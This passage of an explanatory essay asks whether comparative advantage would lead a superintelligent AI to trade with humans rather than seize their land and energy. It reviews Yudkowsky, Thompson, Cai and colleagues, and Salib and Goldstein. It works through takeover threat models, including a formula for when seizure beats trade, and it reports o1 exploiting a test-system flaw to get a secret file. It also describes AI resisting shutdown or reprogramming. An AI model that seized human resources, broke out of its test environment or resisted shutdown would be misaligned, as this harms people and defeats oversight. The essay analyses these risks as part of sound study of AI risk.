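The average doesn't show how people who own nothing would fare. They would need transfers, and Korinek points out that today's tax systems are designed for people who earn income from work. Governments would have to tax something else. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income from the gains from compute, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

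The sums need not be large compared with such an economy. If output were $2,000 a day for each person, the inspector's shortfall of $10 a day would be 0.5% of that. But a fixed payment of $10 would stop being enough as soon as her rent rose again. A fixed share of the income from AI or land would grow with the income that pushes up her rent.

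## Whether trading beats taking, replacing or ignoring

In the example so far, the AI system belongs to a company that obeys the law. The company can buy the inspector's work or leave her alone, and the theorem covers only those two options. An AI system that acted for itself, and that nobody could punish, would have other options. It could take the land and energy people live on, force people to work, or do everything with machines and ignore what happened to people. It would trade only if trade brought it more than any of these.

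### Earth's share of the sunlight

A superintelligence that doesn't care about Earth might not spare it any sunlight, even if doing so required only a tiny sacrifice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) makes this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, in reply to people who expect superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

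Yudkowsky compares people paying for the sunlight to selling Arnault a single cookie for $77. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and have no cheaper way to get one. Ricardo's theorem doesn't establish the second condition. It assumes that both sides will go on living and working where they are, and it includes no comparison between what one side makes on its land and what the other could make there.

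Ricardo's law of comparative advantage doesn't show that people using Earth's sunlight would produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence would with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they did, and that seems right.

His argument also assumes that the superintelligence wants as much energy as it can get. He expects companies to keep building more tenacious AI because it is more profitable, and he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it hand over the secret file. Persistence at an assigned task is weak evidence that an AI system would want the whole output of the Sun. But if there are many superintelligences, Earth would be in danger even if only some of them wanted that much.

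The remaining assumption is that the superintelligence doesn't care about people. By Yudkowsky's figures, keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare that much, but then its concern would protect them whether or not they had anything to sell.

### Being free to refuse

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusions but finds the problem in the theorem's condition that both sides can refuse to trade, which presupposes that each side owns itself. In Ricardo's model, a party that refuses to trade lives on what it produces itself, but a conquered people that refuses may die. The paper points out that even if people could make more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could, it would have a reason to keep them alive but not to pay them, because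 it could probably force them to work.

A threat can also change the terms of trade even if no one carries it out. The inspector refuses any price below 0.5 analyses per inspection because she can make an analysis an hour for herself. If the buyer could take away her home, she might accept 0.1. She would then earn 0.2 analyses an hour, a fifth of what she could make if left alone. This would still look like trade, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that she does at least as well as she would on her own.

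### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of how better AI makes taking people's resources more profitable relative to trading with them. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If she makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, she saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took her 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos, and it would gain 1,000 times as much energy as it saves by trading.

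If the AI became ten times more efficient at both products, the trade would save it only 1 joule, and taking her energy would be worth 10,000 times as much. Similarly, in the running example, if the AI system becomes ten times faster at everything, an hour of the inspector's work still adds 3 analyses, but any energy taken from her produces ten times as many analyses as before.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* then claims that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to take her energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That chance is too low. Her energy for the day would make 50,000 videos, so the AI could expect to gain one video by trying, while a hundred trades would save it 1,000 joules, enough to make 50. If the AI would lose only the day's trade by failing, it would need at least a one in 1,000 chance of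 success. That is still a very small chance, so the paper's point holds.

The essay gives several reasons why countries rarely behave like this. Hardly any country is far better than another at everything. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over intact. An invader also suffers damage, and its own public may object. All but the first reason make seizure less attractive, so they belong in the comparison.

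### When trade is the better choice

The comparison needs five quantities, all in the same unit and over the same period:

- *T* is the AI's net gain from trade, meaning its own share after management costs.
- *S* is what it would gain from people's resources if it seized them.
- *c* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- *K* is the cost of making the attempt.
- *L* is what it loses if the attempt fails, apart from the trade.

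Trade is its best choice only if:

*T* > 0 and *T* > *c* × *S* − *K* − (1 − *c*) × *L*

If *T* is zero or less, the AI is better off using its own machines and ignoring people. If the second condition fails, it is better off attacking. When *K* is zero, attacking becomes worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds (*T* + *L*) ÷ (*S* + *L*).

Suppose the inspector works eight hours a day and the AI keeps half the gross gain, with no management cost. Then *T* is 12 analyses a day. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If the AI system draws 1 kilowatt (an invented figure) and has spare chips, the energy in her food would run it for another 2.4 hours a day, long enough for 2,400 analyses. That is 200 times what the AI gains from trading with her, and the calculation leaves out the other land and energy she uses.

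| What the AI loses if it fails | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| Only the trade | 0.5% |
| The trade and everything it makes itself (24,000 analyses a day) | 91% |

An AI system that would lose everything by failing therefore has a good reason not to attack, even though the trade itself is worth little to it. But if one attack could capture the food energy of a million such people, the system would again need only about a 0.5 per cent chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile, because its own output would be tiny compared with what it could take. The risk of failure deters an AI most when it already has a lot compared with what it could take, but such an AI is also more likely to win.

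For now, any AI system would lose far more than it gained from a war with humans. Extra energy is of little use without chips, and people still run the factories, mines and power stations that chips depend on. AI systems' dependence on this work protects people, but that protection would weaken as machines took over those jobs.

### Trading and raiding in North America

Yudkowsky uses the European conquest of the Americas as a warning. Ricardo's theorem did not guarantee that Europeans would get richer by leaving Native Americans their land than by taking it, because Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more than the land. Others object that colonists traded extensively with Native Americans, mainly for furs and deerskins, and also bought a lot of land. Both are right, because Europeans traded and also took land by force.

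*Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994), models how settlers and Native Americans chose between raiding and trading. According to The American Conservative, the choice depended on how the losses and effort of fighting compared with those of negotiating. Better weapons on one side made fighting easier, while clear land rights that other tribes recognised made bargaining easier.

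Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of their article, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and that warfare became the usual way to settle disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* emphasises the standing army, which dates from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Battles outnumbered treaties in the three decades after 1840. The army reduced *K* in the formula for settlers because soldiers now did the fighting for them.

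Nothing suggests that comparative advantage had disappeared in the meantime. Force had become cheaper, and that was enough.

Even the peaceful decades may have had less free exchange than the number of treaties suggests. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concludes that the US government used its military superiority to push down the prices it paid for land. Sellers who expected to lose a war could not hold out for what the land was worth to them.

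One exception was the French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, who lived unusually peacefully with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century, until the British deported most of the settlers in 1755. The settlers mainly farmed tidal marshes they had drained themselves, so they had less reason to take anyone else's land. Humans might likewise be safer from an AI that wanted resources humans did not use.

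The history supports Yudkowsky's point that gains from trade do not prevent conquest, but it isn't enough to predict what a superintelligence would do. AI could reduce the resources needed for both fighting and bargaining.

### Paying an AI that could steal

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which people own, and gives no weight to human welfare. He then weakens people's position step by step:

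1. People can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than putting up with it. The superintelligence trades.
2. It is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival. It takes only part of their zinc so that they stay.
3. People cannot escape. It taxes them, because they would produce less in future if it took everything.
4. It has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in their future. It may pay for zinc in advance.

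In the second and third cases, the result depends on how patient the superintelligence is. Suppose it can take either 100 tonnes this year and 10 in each later year, or 40 tonnes every year. It chooses 40 every year if it values a tonne next year at two-thirds of a tonne now or more.

The fourth case is the most surprising. People move first and choose whether to produce a surplus for sale or only what they need themselves. The superintelligence then steals, trades or ignores them. These invented payoffs for the superintelligence follow Thompson's ranking:

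| What people produce | It steals | It trades | It ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus for sale | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Only what they need | 1 | 6, but one period later | 3 |

People expect the superintelligence to steal any surplus, so they produce only what they need. Stealing now brings it just 1, so it either ignores them or pays them in advance to produce more. It pays them if getting 6 from trade in the next period is worth at least as much as getting 3 now from ignoring them. In general, it pays them if *β* ≥ *I* ÷ *E*, where *β* is the present value of one unit next period, *I* is its payoff from ignoring people and *E* is its payoff from trade. People keep their side of the bargain because otherwise it would take what they have. It pays them because it cannot steal zinc that they have not yet produced.

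Thompson takes this idea from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2004), a study of West Central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Middlemen travelled inland in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns and were often strong enough to rob the villages that produced these goods, and no government could stop them. Leeson argues that the villagers made trade possible by dealing on credit and by demanding tribute from visiting traders to compensate for the risk.

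However, the caravans wanted goods and then moved on, whereas a superintelligence might want the land. It could take a zinc mine, for example, and extract the remaining zinc with machines. Thompson's game doesn't include that move. If *β* is 0.9, paying in advance is worth 5.4 to the superintelligence, so it would take the mine if doing so were worth more than 5.4. Colonial powers took control of West Central Africa itself between 1895 and about 1910.

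In a footnote, Thompson says that a superintelligence would value human output because people would have a comparative advantage in zinc. This assumes that the superintelligence's time stays scarce and that it has no better use for whatever people live on. Thompson also expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Patience protects people if the superintelligence wants their future output, but if it wants their land, a longer future makes the land more valuable to it too.

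Avoiding catastrophe is also a low bar. The superintelligence never trades in the second and third cases, because it does better by taking part of the output for nothing. Thompson accepts that it might become a "rational slave-owner", which would feed and educate people only as far as doing so benefited it. He also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that ignores people but harms them, for example through pollution, and suggests that they could offer it something to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer if it needed nothing from them.

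### A model in which people and AI ignore each other

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), people and much more powerful AI don't trade with each other. The model has a fixed amount of money, which circulates until everyone's holdings settle. Each party spends fixed fractions of its money on itself and on the others, and chooses those fractions to get the most utility in the long run. Each dollar it spends with a given seller gives it a fixed amount of utility.

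With one person and one AI, the person's holdings settle at:

her share of the money = AI's fraction ÷ (AI's fraction + her fraction)

Each fraction is the share of its money that one side spends on the other. If the AI spends everything on her, she ends up with all the money if she spends nothing on the AI, and half if she spends everything. Buying from the AI therefore has to at least double the utility she gets from a dollar. The same condition applies to the AI, and neither side buys anything from the other unless both conditions hold.

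Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI systems and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AI systems therefore never buy from people, so money that people spend on AI never returns to them. Anyone who kept buying from AI would run out of money. In the long run, people do best to buy only from one another, so they gain nothing from the AI systems.

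The model leaves out price adjustment and differences in relative productivity, which Ricardo's theorem depends on, so its result does not refute the theorem. Suppose analyses sell for $1 each and an inspector charges $3 for an inspection. The company won't buy from her, because its AI system can do an inspection in the time it takes to make $2 worth of analyses. In the model she keeps charging too much, whereas in a market she would cut her price to, say, $1.50, and the company would save 50 cents by buying from her. The model also gives each seller a single product, so it cannot represent an AI that is much better than people at analyses but only a little better at inspections, which is the kind of difference that creates comparative advantage.

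In the running example, the doubling rule permits trade at only one price, 1 analysis per inspection, whereas Ricardo's theorem permits any price between 0.5 and 2. At a price of 1, the inspector gets twice as many analyses as she could make in the same time, and the company gets twice as many inspections for each analysis it gives up as it would without trade. At any other price, one of them gets less than double. If their opportunity costs differed by less than a factor of 4, no price would satisfy the rule.

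The model also gives utility now and utility much later equal weight, yet a sick person might reasonably spend her last dollar on a cure. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, notes that spending in the earlier model does not depend on how much money each party has, and sets up a version that allows for both wealth and discounting. In its example, a person with one unit of money gets utility of 100 by spending it on AI or 5 by spending it on another person. If the AI never spends the money back and the other person always does, she prefers to spend it on the other person only if she discounts each step by less than about 2.5 per cent.

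Part of the result still holds. If AI buys nothing from people, people can't keep buying from it out of their earnings. They would have to sell what they own, including land, or do without AI, which would be tolerable only if they still had enough land and energy, much as in Restrepo's zone without AGI.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Law might change the payoffs before AI becomes too powerful to punish. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Salib and Goldstein define AGIs as systems at least as smart as people that can carry out long-term plans, and expect their goals to differ somewhat from people's.

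Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can't achieve its goals if the company shuts it down or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. With invented numbers, the AI's payoffs might be:

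| | People stay peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful | 3 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 4 | 1 |

People's payoffs mirror these, so both sides attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein reject three simpler remedies. Threatening an AI with punishment would do little to deter it if it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would be hard for an AI to trust, since people could withdraw it later, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

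But they could make many small deals. People might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future deals. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful, each side gets 5 from peace and still gets 4 from launching a surprise attack. Property also gives the AI something a court can take away, so fines and other penalties begin to work, as they do with corporations. In the formula given earlier, trade raises *T* and property raises *L*.

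Even then, war remains possible. In the table, attacking is still the better response if the other side is about to attack, so peace depends on each side trusting the other not to attack. Rights enforced by courts could help build that trust while both sides still depend on the courts.

The larger difficulty is that future trade has to stay valuable. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep an absolute advantage in some work for a while. For the period after that, they rely on Noah Smith's argument, which holds only while AI time stays scarce. An hour of the inspector's work adds at most 0.3 per cent to what one AI system can make, which gives the system little reason to keep the peace. The proposal therefore looks most promising for AI of roughly human ability that still needs people to supply its chips and power.

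Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea" and that the law should also impose duties on AI systems. One of those duties might have to concern land, because an AI that can own property can outbid the inspector for her home instead of seizing it.
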